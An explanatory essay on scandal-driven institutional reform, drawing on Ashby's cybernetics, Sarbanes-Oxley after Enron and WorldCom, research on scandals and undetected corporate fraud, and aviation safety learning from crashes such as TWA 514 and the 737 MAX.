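# Scandal-driven reform: how far institutional control depends on visible, survivable failures

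## How failure corrects institutions, and what that needs

Scandal-driven reform is a pattern in which the institutions that oversee companies, technologies or public services change their rules mainly after a highly visible failure. The United States rewrote its corporate accounting law after the energy company Enron collapsed, and aviation authorities have based much of their rulebook on crash investigations. Someone has to be harmed before the correction starts, but the pattern also lets institutions control things they do not understand well. People disagree about whether the same method could work for advanced AI, because some AI failures might be sudden, hidden or irreversible.

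Institutional control works better than one would expect from comparing the overseers with the firms they oversee. Airliners rarely crash, and medicines sold in pharmacies are rarely poisonous. Yet a legislature has a few hundred members, most of them without training in accountancy, pharmacology or reactor physics, and inspectors see only a small sample of what happens inside firms. The firms have more staff, more data and more time to think about the rules than the people who write them.

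### The law of requisite variety

That simple view has an exact form, which comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, set out regulation as a game between two players. (W. Ross Ashby was a psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House, a hospital in Gloucester.) One player, D, stands for whatever disturbs a system, and the other, R, is the regulator. D moves first and picks a row of a table. R sees the move and picks a column. The cell where row and column meet gives the outcome, and R wins if it is the outcome R wanted. Ashby's smallest table has three disturbances and three responses:

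| | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | b | a | c |
| Disturbance 2 | a | c | b |
| Disturbance 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose a is the good outcome. R gets a every time by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, R can only get b or c against disturbance 3, whether it chooses α or β.

In this table no column holds the same outcome twice, so R can keep the outcome the same only by changing its response whenever the disturbance changes. Ashby proved that for any such table, with r rows and c columns, R cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. R needs a different column for each row in which it produces the same outcome, so after c rows it has used every column and must allow a new outcome. With nine disturbances and three responses, there are therefore at least three outcomes.

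Measuring variety as the logarithm of the number of distinct possibilities turns the division into a subtraction: V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses). This is the law of requisite variety. A regulator can hold outcomes steady only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances. Ashby stressed that the law is a fact about how a table can be filled in, so no new device can overturn it. In a trivial application, a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and exposure needs a camera with at least twenty settings. Ashby also applied the law to Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly called total, and replied that as a regulator he had a capacity of only one man-power. Ashby left that statement for the future to test and liked it mainly because it was exact.

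The puzzle is sharper for a parliament than for a dictator. Part of the answer is that the law assumes no column repeats an outcome. If a column does repeat outcomes, many disturbances end in the same place even when R does nothing, so R needs less variety. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, call this effect buffering and subtract a further constant for it. They warn that the popular strong version of the law, which says a controller must always have at least as much variety as the disturbances, does not hold in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet still finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment.

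Firms deal with most bad loans, loose bolts and contaminated batches before they reach the public. An overseer needs to be able to respond only to the problems that get through, but even those are far more than any legislature could list in advance.

### Control that starts from the damage

The game also assumes that R sees D's move before the outcome arrives, which is sometimes realistic. When a cat approaches, a mouse may reach its hole before the claws strike. As Ashby put it, the mouse has then reacted to the threat and not to the disaster. This is anticipatory control, which acts on the cause of a disturbance before any damage appears.

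Ashby calls a regulator error-controlled when it receives information about a disturbance only through the damage the disturbance has begun to do. A thermostat on a water bath is an example. When someone is about to plunge a cold flask into the bath, the thermostat receives no information about this until the water begins to cool. The body's oxygen supply depends partly on a mechanism with the same limitation, in which a long shortage of oxygen leads to an increase in red blood cells.

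Responding to failures after they occur requires less knowledge of their causes. The body makes more red blood cells when it lacks oxygen, whether the person has heart disease or has moved to a high mountain, and the mechanism needs no information about which. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) shows that, under very broad conditions, any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that their structures must match. A legislature does not match a bank in this way, but an institution can do without a full model if it accepts some damage and therefore less than the best possible regulation. For example, a parliament that responds to factory fires after they happen does not need to know in advance everything that could burn.

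Such a regulator can never be perfect. Ashby first shows formally that if its response depends only on the outcome, the outcomes vary as much as the disturbances do, and it achieves no regulation at all, however one builds it. He then gives a plainer argument. The regulator gets all its information about disturbances through the outcomes, so the better it holds them constant, the less information it gets. If it held them completely constant, it would get none.

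Ashby argued that a regulator guided only by its errors gets less information the better it prevents them. For institutions, this would mean that an inspectorate that prevents nearly all accidents has few left to learn from. The argument applies only partly to inspectors, because they can also read records, question staff and study near misses. It applies in full to an overseer that acts only on scandal.

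Ashby explained why thermostats work despite the formal argument, which treats outcomes as either fine or fatal. In many real systems, harm comes in degrees. A land animal passes through many stages of thirst before it dies, and the early stages give warning. Small errors, as Ashby wrote, "make possible a regulation against great errors." His explanation does not cover cases where the first sign of trouble is a great error.

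### When a trial can be lethal

A thermostat always reacts to cold water in the same way, but a legislature that passes a reform changes how the system will react from then on. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes a machine that can also change how it reacts, the homeostat, which Ashby built. It has four units, each carrying a pivoted magnet, and each unit's output pushes the magnets of the others. Under some settings the magnets return to the centre after a nudge, and under others they move further from it. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees off centre, a switch steps to new settings, which Ashby took from a table of random numbers. There are 390,625 combinations of settings, and the switches keep stepping until they reach one that holds the magnets steady.

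Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. An ordinary automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round will deepen every roll until the aeroplane crashes. A homeostat connected the same way would also deepen the roll at first, but once the roll grew large enough to trip its switches, it would try other connections until it found one that levelled the wings.

This is trial and error, which Ashby defined strictly. The organism makes trials only when something irritates it, and each trial lasts a finite time. The next trial is no better than the last, "but only different", and the process stops at the first one that brings relief. Human reformers can improve on this, since an inquiry into the cause of a failure makes the next rule more likely to work than the last. But they also tend to stop when they get relief, and relief from public anger can come well before anyone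 has removed the cause.

Ashby acknowledged that the method works only if the switches trip before the system reaches the limits compatible with life. He imagined a homeostat in an environment where one state releases a powerful spring that drags the magnets away from the centre, although the states next to it are normal. The machine would not avoid that state, because nothing on the way there deviates enough to trip a switch. He concluded that the method is "essentially useless" in an environment with such "lethal" discontinuities.

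He wanted his machine to model the living brain, which fails in the same places, so he did not mean this as a criticism. A stalking cat keeps the landscape looking peaceful to its prey for as long as it can, so that mortal danger comes suddenly, and anyone who poisons vermin has to make sure that the first dose kills.

Two other weaknesses on Ashby's list have counterparts in government. The first is that harm can occur without the signal that should change behaviour. Animals spit out strychnine, which is intensely bitter, but have no defence against a poison without taste or smell. Ashby also cited a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, and whose mother had several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. The second weakness is timing. The homeostat needed a device that let its switches move only every two or three seconds, because a trial abandoned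 too early has no time to succeed, and a bad trial kept too long does serious damage.

Even where no trial is lethal, success may take too many trials. Ashby wrote that success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure. He calculated how long a search would take if each setting had a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and finding a setting that suited one environment took about a second. Finding a setting that suited three environments would take about a minute and a half, and finding one that suited twenty would take 3.2 billion centuries.

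By the time of the textbook he had come to dislike the phrase "trial and error" and preferred "hunt and stick", since the attempts continue until the system reaches a state that it does not leave. That state can be death as well as success. If a blind search can reach both a solution and a fatal state, it ends in whichever it reaches first.

### From a failure to a working rule

An institution that corrects itself through failures has to get through a sequence of steps. A failure occurs. Somebody with the power to act notices it. Investigators trace it to a cause. The institution changes a rule, or the way it enforces one. Then it keeps the change in force after the public has moved on to other things. A break at any step leaves the hazard where it was, and the sequence as a whole depends on five conditions:

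| Condition | What it requires | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Survivable | After the failure the overseeing institution still exists and can still change the system that failed | Nobody is left to apply the lesson |
| Visible | The overseer learns of the failure and recognises it as one | Harm continues, as with the tasteless poison |
| Attributable | Investigators can trace the failure to the cause that a reform would have to change | The reform changes something else |
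| Repeated | Failures of the same kind come often enough to learn from | One event has to stand for a whole class, and may be a fluke |
| Correctable in time | A correction is working before the next failure of that kind | Failures outrun the reforms |

Here, a failure is survivable if the institution survives it, whether or not the victims do. A plane crash that kills everyone on board can be survivable in this sense, because the aviation authority, the airlines and the manufacturer still exist afterwards.

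Attribution requires some knowledge of causes, which error control seemed not to need. A water-bath that has cooled needs only heat, whatever cooled it, but a legislature must choose among many possible rules, so it has to know roughly which one would have prevented the harm. For this it needs a model of the part that failed, which is much easier to build than a model of the whole system. Investigators can build it after the event, when they know where to look.

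The last two conditions conflict. An institution learns slowly from failures that come once a century, but it may not have time to fix the cause of failures that come every week. The outcome depends on how the gap between failures compares with the reform lag, the time from a failure to a correction that works in practice. If one kind of failure happens every two years and the reform lag is six years, the institution should expect about three more before the remedy takes hold. Whether it can survive them depends on how bad each one is.

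Suppose, as a made-up example, that a technology contains k unknown hazards, each of which is discovered only through its first failure and never causes another. If an institution has the same independent probability s of surviving each first failure, it survives to learn about all the hazards with probability sᵏ. With fifty hazards and s at 0.99, that probability is about 0.61. With only ten hazards and s at 0.9, it is about 0.35. For a 90% chance of surviving fifty hazards, s would have to be about 0.9979, which means a roughly 1 in 475 chance that the institution does not survive a given first failure.

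The assumptions are crude and err in both directions. A remedy for one hazard often covers several others, which lowers k, and an institution that has survived a few failures may have become better at containing the next, which raises s. Remedies also fail, and the same hazard can then recur and prove fatal. If hazards differ in severity, the chance of surviving all of them is at most the chance of surviving the worst, so a single hazard with even odds of survival caps the total at one half, however mild the rest are.

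Where s is practically 1, as for an aviation authority facing any single crash, the number of hazards stops mattering to the institution's survival, and the institution can keep learning from failures for as long as people will bear the losses. Where s is lower, the number of hazards left to chance matters a great deal, and finding and removing a hazard before it causes a failure takes its factor out of the multiplication.

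## Financial reporting: Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron and WorldCom

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is usually named as Enron's legacy, but it needed a second scandal, at WorldCom, before it could pass. In October 2001 Enron acknowledged that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, was looking into conflicts of interest in the company's partnerships. These partnerships had kept debts off Enron's balance sheet, largely within the accounting rules of the time. By December Enron was bankrupt. In April 2002 the House of Representatives passed a fairly mild bill by Michael Oxley, a Republican. A tougher bill by Paul Sarbanes, a Democratic senator, faced a nearly evenly divided Senate.

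On 25 June the telephone company WorldCom announced an investigation into its own accounts. It had shifted costs between accounts to inflate its profits, and an internal auditor had raised the alarm that spring. About a month later it filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history, which cost its stockholders over $180 billion. Share prices were falling and congressional elections were approaching. Oxley thought the legislation was moving too fast and complained that "summary executions would get about 85 votes in the Senate right now". The final bill passed 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July, five weeks after WorldCom's announcement. The SEC Historical Society's *WorldCom and the Rush to Legislate* concludes that if the scandals had ended with Enron, Oxley's bill would probably have passed instead.

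The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors, who until then had mostly policed themselves. Chief executives and finance chiefs had to personally certify their companies' accounts, and they could lose bonuses if misconduct led to a restatement. The act banned most company loans to executives. It required the audit committee, the board members who oversee the auditor, to consist entirely of directors with no other financial tie to the company. Auditors could no longer sell certain consulting services to the companies they audited. Section 404, which proved the most expensive part, required managers to assess their own internal controls over financial reporting and auditors to report on them. Congress also required fuller disclosure of off-balance-sheet dealings, the provision that most directly addressed what Enron had done.

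### Proposals waiting for a scandal

Most of these ideas were years old. In the 1980s, the political scientist John Kingdon explained why old ideas so often become law after a shock. Advocates, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, carry proposals for years until a "policy window" opens and they can attach one to a problem people are suddenly worried about. Windows open when the national mood shifts, elected officials change, or a focusing event occurs. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, later defined focusing events more strictly as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or show that greater harm is possible. The public learns of them at about the same time as officials do, so officials cannot settle the matter privately.

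Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, applied Kingdon's scheme to the act in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She found two of the three triggers. The scandals were the focusing event, and the public mood had shifted. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with much confidence in big business fell from 28% in June 2001 to 20% a year later. Congress had not changed hands, though its members were about to face the voters. Romano also noted that confidence in business rises and falls with share prices, so some of the anger may have come from investment losses unrelated to fraud.

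Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting in the 1970s, decades before the 2002 ban. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC under President Clinton, pushed for a ban for years and settled for a partial one in November 2000. The 2002 act banned two of the services he had failed to get banned. Stock exchanges had also been asking listed companies for fully independent audit committees since 1999. Romano considers a campaign finance reform the most opportunistic use of the window. It had stalled before Enron and passed after it, although nobody alleged that Enron's political donations had caused its collapse.

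Romano's main criticism was that Congress ignored available evidence. She reviewed sixteen studies of whether fully independent audit committees are associated with better company performance or fewer accounting problems. Ten found no improvement, one had inconsistent results, and five found a benefit, though she judged three of those five unreliable. A few studies suggested that having a financial expert on the committee mattered more than full independence, yet the act only required companies to disclose whether they had one. She recommended making the governance rules optional and requiring periodic review of any law Congress passes in an emergency.

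Before 2002, many companies chose how independent their audit committees would be, so studies of those companies cannot show directly what happens when unwilling companies have to comply. Romano also recognized that well-run companies may simply choose better committees, in which case forcing such committees on other companies would achieve little.

Using existing proposals also helps by greatly shortening the reform lag. A good rule can take years to draft, and in 2002 the best opportunity for reform lasted about five weeks. But existing proposals weaken attribution, another of the five conditions for learning from failure, because the proposal that happens to be ready may have little to do with what went wrong.

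John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, defended the act in 2007 mainly on points that Romano had left aside. He thought its most important parts were the new oversight board and the rules on internal controls, which gave auditors and managers reasons to do work they had been neglecting. He added that the costs came early and were easy to count, while the benefits were spread over many investors and many years. In 2014 he and Suraj Srinivasan, an accounting scholar, reviewed more than 120 papers on the act. The quality of financial reporting seemed to have risen, and the costs had fallen over time after hitting small companies hardest. But they found only weak evidence that the act had caused the improvement, and could not say whether it had done more good than harm overall. Because the act covered nearly all listed companies at about the same time, there were few comparable companies to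 serve as a control group.

### Two centuries of scandals and rules

Sarbanes-Oxley is a single case, so it cannot establish whether regulation generally follows scandal. In *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018) studied that question in 26 countries between 1800 and 2015. They searched leading newspapers, scholarly histories and legal records, and asked local experts to check the lists. They counted an event as a scandal if it caused an outcry and the public condemned it as morally or legally wrong, even if the conduct was legal. They found 2,244 corporate scandals, 888 strictly about accounting, and 1,081 regulations, 613 on accounting. The journal had accepted their design before they had results, which makes it harder to report only the tests that worked.

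For every country and year they recorded whether the press had reported at least one new scandal and whether at least one new regulation had come in. Then they tested whether scandals in the previous three years helped to predict a regulation, after allowing for regulations in those same years, and repeated the test in the other direction. Economists call this a Granger test. It shows whether one series helps to forecast another, which is weaker than showing that one causes the other. Their estimates compare a country that had at least one such event in each of the previous three years with a country that had none:

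| Event in each of the past three years | Change in the chance of a new scandal | Change in the chance of a new regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Scandal | +31% | +6% |
| Regulation | +12% | +13% |

Scandals predict regulation, as is commonly believed, but this effect is the smallest in the table. Regulation predicts later scandals about twice as strongly. If new rules reduced misconduct, and the number of scandals tracked misconduct, regulation should be followed by fewer scandals. When the countries were analyzed separately, the link from regulation to later scandals was positive and statistically significant in 15 of the 26. It was negative only in Finland, where it was not statistically significant.

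The link from scandals to regulation is significant for 1946 to 2015 as a whole but absent before the end of the Second World War. For 1970 to 2015 taken alone, scandals do not predict regulation, nor does regulation predict scandals. That period includes Sarbanes-Oxley, the standard example of scandal-driven reform. The link is clearer in emerging markets than in developed ones, and when Hail and colleagues kept only accounting scandals and accounting rules, it held only in their least demanding test.

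The recent gap is probably partly statistical. Scandals averaged 4.2 a year across all the countries before 1970 and 33.1 a year afterwards. Between 1970 and 2015 Japan had only eight years without a scandal and Britain only six, which left few scandal-free years for comparison. Regulators may also have become quicker. WorldCom was exposed in 2002 and the act followed that same year, and a test that uses only the preceding years would miss a response that fast.

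The link from regulation to later scandals is harder to interpret. Managers may move their misconduct to places the new rules do not reach. In the months before it failed in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers made its debts look smaller through short-term deals that its auditor accepted as within the rules. Governments may fail to enforce the rules they pass, or the rules themselves may do damage. In 1861, Germany required companies to report assets at fair value, then reversed the requirement after it contributed to a financial bubble in the early 1870s.

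A more charitable reading is that rules turn tolerated conduct into recognised wrongdoing. American companies had long treated bribes to foreign officials as a cost of doing business. After Congress outlawed them in 1977, the SEC brought 8 cases in the first ten years and more than 50 within twenty. On this reading, a rise in scandals means oversight has started to work. Laws passed after a scandal are also hard to interpret, because a government might pass them to fix the problem or to look busy. Hail and colleagues say their data cannot separate these explanations, and that several may hold at once.

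Past regulation in Britain predicts later regulation in the other countries, as does past regulation in France. Japan passed its own version of the internal-control rules in 2006, after domestic scandals that resembled Enron, and Canada, Germany, France, Australia and Italy adopted similar laws. A country can therefore use a remedy developed after another country's failure, provided it trusts that country's diagnosis.

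### After the attention fades

Hail and colleagues found only 13 clear cases of deregulation in two centuries, but Columbia law professor John Coffee has described how rules can weaken without anyone repealing them. After a crash, millions of investors who are normally too scattered to organise become angry together, and politicians who take up their cause can pass laws over the industry's objections. The investors then lose interest, while the industry keeps lobbying and following the details. Agencies grant exemptions, delay rules and lose funding. Coffee calls this cycle the regulatory sine curve. He therefore rejected the periodic review that Romano wanted, because it would come when mostly the industry was still paying attention.

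Congress tightened banking law after the 2008 financial crisis and later loosened it, and three large banks then failed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of banks above $100 billion. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. Signature Bank failed the same weekend and First Republic some weeks later. Both were also below the $250 billion threshold.

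It is debatable how much of this the loosening caused. The Federal Reserve's own review blamed the managers of Silicon Valley Bank and the supervisors who had seen weaknesses without forcing the bank to fix them. It added that looser rules and milder supervision after 2018 had made the supervisors' work harder. But the bank lost its money on long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and the official stress tests of those years mostly assumed falling rates, so the older rules might not have saved it.

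Sarbanes-Oxley has weakened less than Coffee's curve might suggest. Dodd-Frank, a product of the next crisis, permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor's report on internal controls, and a 2012 law let newly listed ones delay it for up to five years. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that Sarbanes-Oxley made members of the audit oversight board too hard to remove, but it left the board in place. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC. The board survived partly because the measure was in a budget bill, where the Senate's parliamentarian ruled it did not belong. The board's chair left that summer at the SEC's request.

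### The frauds nobody finds

An overseer that waits for scandals needs to know what share of misconduct becomes one, which is hard to measure because undetected misconduct can't be counted directly. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to get around this problem. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001, and all of them came under suspicion when Enron fell. They had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine them closely, while short sellers, who profit when share prices fall, and journalists looked for the next Enron.

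Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so the companies could not have known that extra scrutiny was coming when they began. If, hypothetically, investigators exposed fraud at 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of the others, then ordinary scrutiny would catch one fraud in three, assuming that fraud was equally common in both groups and that the extra scrutiny caught all of it among the Andersen clients.

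The detection rate depended on the kind of misconduct. Ordinary scrutiny caught 29% of frauds of the kind auditors detect, 34% of misstatements that force a company to correct its accounts, 47% of frauds that led to shareholder lawsuits and 52% of cases the SEC pursued. The economists trust the two lowest figures most, because a new auditor is well placed to find those kinds of misconduct and poorly placed to find others, such as price fixing. Their best estimate, which pools those two figures, is that about one third of frauds come to light, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

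The estimated detection rate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies and that the special scrutiny of them found every fraud. By eight measures, the clients were no more dishonest from 1998 to 2000. The gap in detected fraud also disappeared in 2004 to 2006, after the scrutiny had ended, which suggests that these companies were not permanently easier to catch. The second assumption is surely false, but any frauds the scrutiny missed would make the true detection rate lower than the estimate.

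The error could also run the other way, because new auditors who feared becoming the next Andersen may have insisted on corrections where a calmer auditor would have accepted a judgement call. That would make ordinary scrutiny look worse than it is. The figure for auditor-detected fraud also rests on only 21 cases.

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dyck and colleagues estimated that only a third of frauds surface, which implies that roughly 10% of large companies were committing fraud, with an interval from 7% to 14%. These are alleged frauds, since the companies settled the lawsuits before any court could rule on intent. They put the cost to shareholders at 1.6% of the value of listed companies a year, or $254 billion in 2004. Complying with Sarbanes-Oxley cost about $19.9 billion a year,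 so the act would pay for itself if it cut the share of companies committing fraud by one percentage point, though the economists do not claim to know whether it did.

Corporate fraud, like intrusion into computer networks, can go unnoticed. Whether it comes to light depends heavily on who has a reason to report it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees, journalists and industry-specific regulators did more to expose fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 than investors, the SEC and auditors did. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or stood to gain financially. Dodd-Frank later created an SEC programme that pays whistleblowers a share of the fines.

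The Andersen episode also affects how to interpret the two centuries of scandals. Closer scrutiny could not change how many frauds Andersen's former clients had committed by December 2001, but it exposed them at two to three times the rate at other companies. A new regulation that makes people look harder could likewise increase the number of scandals while misconduct stayed level or fell. That would produce the positive link that Hail and colleagues found between regulation and later scandals, and a legislature watching only the headlines would conclude that its reform had failed.

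## Commercial aviation: learning from crashes and near misses

A corporate fraud can stay hidden for years, but when an airliner is lost, the airline and air traffic control know within hours, the public learns soon after, and no one disputes that a failure has happened. Civil aviation has used this visibility to build a routine for turning crashes into rules, and flying has become dozens of times safer while that routine has been in place. The industry is one of the strongest cases for correction by failure.

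### How a crash becomes a rule

Airliners carry two recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound, in cases built to withstand impact and fire. Investigators can therefore reconstruct a flight even if nobody survives it.

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514, a Boeing 727, hit a mountain in Virginia 25 nautical miles from Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reconstructed the descent in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975). The data recorder had stored little more than altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration, but this was enough to show that the aircraft had descended steadily from 7,000 feet to about 1,750.

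The cockpit recording showed why. A controller had cleared the flight for its approach while it was still 44 miles from the airport. The captain noticed that his chart showed a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but he thought the clearance allowed the crew to descend to 1,800 feet, a minimum that applied only closer to the airport. A warning horn sounded seconds before the impact.

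The next step is an investigator separate from the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules and runs air traffic control, so a crash investigation often has to examine the FAA itself. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the FAA's parent department in 1975, the year the board finished its work on Flight 514. The board blamed the crew's decision to descend and traced that decision to unclear air traffic procedures. It added that the FAA had known for several years that people misunderstood the terminology and had not acted in time, which the FAA would have had reason to leave out if it had been investigating itself.

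The board publishes the causes it identifies, its recommendations and its members' dissents, so pilots, airlines and foreign regulators can judge the reasoning. It made 14 recommendations to the FAA after Flight 514, but it cannot compel anyone to follow them.

The FAA can order safety changes, and its strongest tool for faults in aircraft is the airworthiness directive, which requires every operator of a given model to inspect, repair or change something by a deadline. Aircraft of one model are nearly identical, so a part that breaks in one may break in thousands, and a single crash can lead to fixes across a whole fleet. The FAA can also require new equipment. After Flight 514, it made large airliners carry a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm while there is still time to climb. Congress sometimes legislates changes itself after a disaster, as it did with the 1,500-hour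 minimum for airline pilots and with locked cockpit doors.

Other countries have agreed to a similar routine under the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, which obliges states to investigate accidents and report on them, but many do not comply. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), found that states had completed only 63% of reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 as the treaty requires. The share was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025.

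### The long fall in deaths

Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, measures safety by asking how likely a passenger is to die after boarding a flight. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the figures that he and Jan Reig Torra calculated for commercial flights worldwide:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
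| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, roughly halving every decade, with no sign yet of levelling off. Fatal accidents per flight also fell, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to IATA.

The latest year was worse. IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, against a five-year average of six, and 394 people died on board, against an average of 198. Over three quarters of those deaths came from two crashes, of an Air India flight and of the airliner that collided with a helicopter near Washington. With so few crashes, one more or less can change a year's result, and so can the rules for counting. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026)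 gives a 2025 rate of 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights, but it leaves out the Air India crash because investigators have not yet settled its cause. Including it would raise the rate to about 0.11. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) omits the same crash and reports a 60% fall in the fatal accident rate between the last two decades.

None of these figures shows that learning from crashes caused the improvement, because aircraft also got better. Airbus divides jets into four generations and finds that the newest has about a third of the accident rate of the one before. Between the second and third generations, the rate of crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground fell by 87%, which Airbus credits to navigation displays and terrain warnings. Airbus has a commercial interest in this explanation, since its aircraft made 79% of the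 newest generation's flights in 2025. Newer jets may also go to better-run airlines.

The two explanations overlap, however. The terrain-warning systems that Airbus credits descend from equipment that the FAA required after Flight 514. Technology also cannot easily explain why safety differs so much between countries whose airlines buy from the same few manufacturers. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their safety records, and passengers in the worst group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best. Older aircraft and poorer airports account for some of that gap. Training, inspection and investigation are the most likely sources of much of the rest, though the figures cannot separate the effects of these factors.

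### From crashes to near misses

As Ashby warned, an error-controlled regulator gets less information as it succeeds. Eight fatal accidents a year, scattered over the world and mostly unlike one another, give aviation little to learn from. The industry addressed this by studying near misses, events that could have ended in serious harm but did not, and Flight 514 was again the turning point.

Six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), the pilots reported it through a programme United had recently started for reporting safety problems anonymously. United warned its other pilots and notified the FAA. But the industry had no accepted way to pass such a warning quickly from one airline to another, and the TWA crew never got it.

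In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential reporting programme for the whole industry, and that August it asked NASA to run it. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers and others describe what went wrong, and NASA analyses the reports and sends out alerts about hazards. By 1996 it had handled more than 338,000 reports and issued over 2,500 alerts. In March of that year it received 2,568 reports, 1,815 of them from airline pilots.

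Near-miss reports depend on protecting the people who make them. A pilot who descends too early, notices and climbs again may leave no trace that anyone would look for, so often only that pilot can report the mistake. If a report could cost pilots their licences, most would sensibly keep quiet. The designers of ASRS therefore had to change the incentives, as rewards for whistleblowers do in cases of corporate fraud.

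NASA and the FAA protect people who report safety problems in two ways. NASA removes details that could identify them, and because it neither licenses nor punishes pilots, they have less to fear from it than from the FAA. By its own account, NASA had not broken a single reporter's confidentiality in twenty years. The FAA also waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. Some careless pilots escape a penalty, but the regulator accepts this to get information it could not otherwise have.

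Voluntary reports cannot show how often a hazard occurs, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent, and crews cannot report errors they do not notice. To fill part of this gap, many airlines now download the recordings of ordinary flights and look for landings that were too fast, descents that were too steep or warnings that went off. If dozens of crews get a terrain warning at the same point on an approach and all recover, the approach needs redesigning before a crew crashes. Here too the FAA has promised not to use the data for punishment, except in cases of crime or deliberate wrongdoing. Nuclear regulators study partial accidents, which they call precursors, in a similar way.

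The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) built a safety programme from this material. The FAA, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the team in the late 1990s, after a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The team first analysed past crashes to find the most common causes of death, then chose the measures likely to save the most lives, and its members adopted most of them voluntarily. From 2007 it could also use flight data and voluntary reports that airlines had pooled. By the team's own count, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% in about a decade. Newer aircraft would have brought some of that fall anyway, but the team was exercising anticipatory control, using records of past failures to act on hazards before they caused another crash.

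### The 737 MAX: a known hazard and a second crash

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had equipped this new version of the 737 with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on this aircraft that sensor was giving false readings.

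The same aircraft had almost crashed the night before. That crew, helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, regained control by switching off the motors that move the tail surface. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's maintenance entry left out the most alarming symptoms. The next crew did not learn of the near miss, whereas the United pilots of 1974 had at least warned their own airline.

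Within ten days the FAA had issued an emergency airworthiness directive that reminded crews how to switch off the motors, but the faulty design remained in service while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that the design, if left uncorrected, could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. For comparison, Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents in the entire world jet fleet from 2016 to 2025. The public learned of the estimate a year later, when a U.S. House committee released it.

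Despite the estimate, the FAA had a reason not to ground the aircraft at once. Fifteen crashes over a service life of about 45 years come to one every three years for a fleet of several thousand aircraft, and only a few hundred were flying at the time. On those figures, the chance of a second crash in the few months before the new software arrived was around 1%.

On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after MCAS acted on another false reading, killing 157 people. The pilots had switched off the motors that move the tail surface, as the FAA advised, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move it by hand, so they switched the motors back on. When an event happens that was estimated to have a one-in-a-hundred chance, a mistaken estimate is a better explanation than bad luck. The analysts had assumed that nearly every crew would respond correctly.

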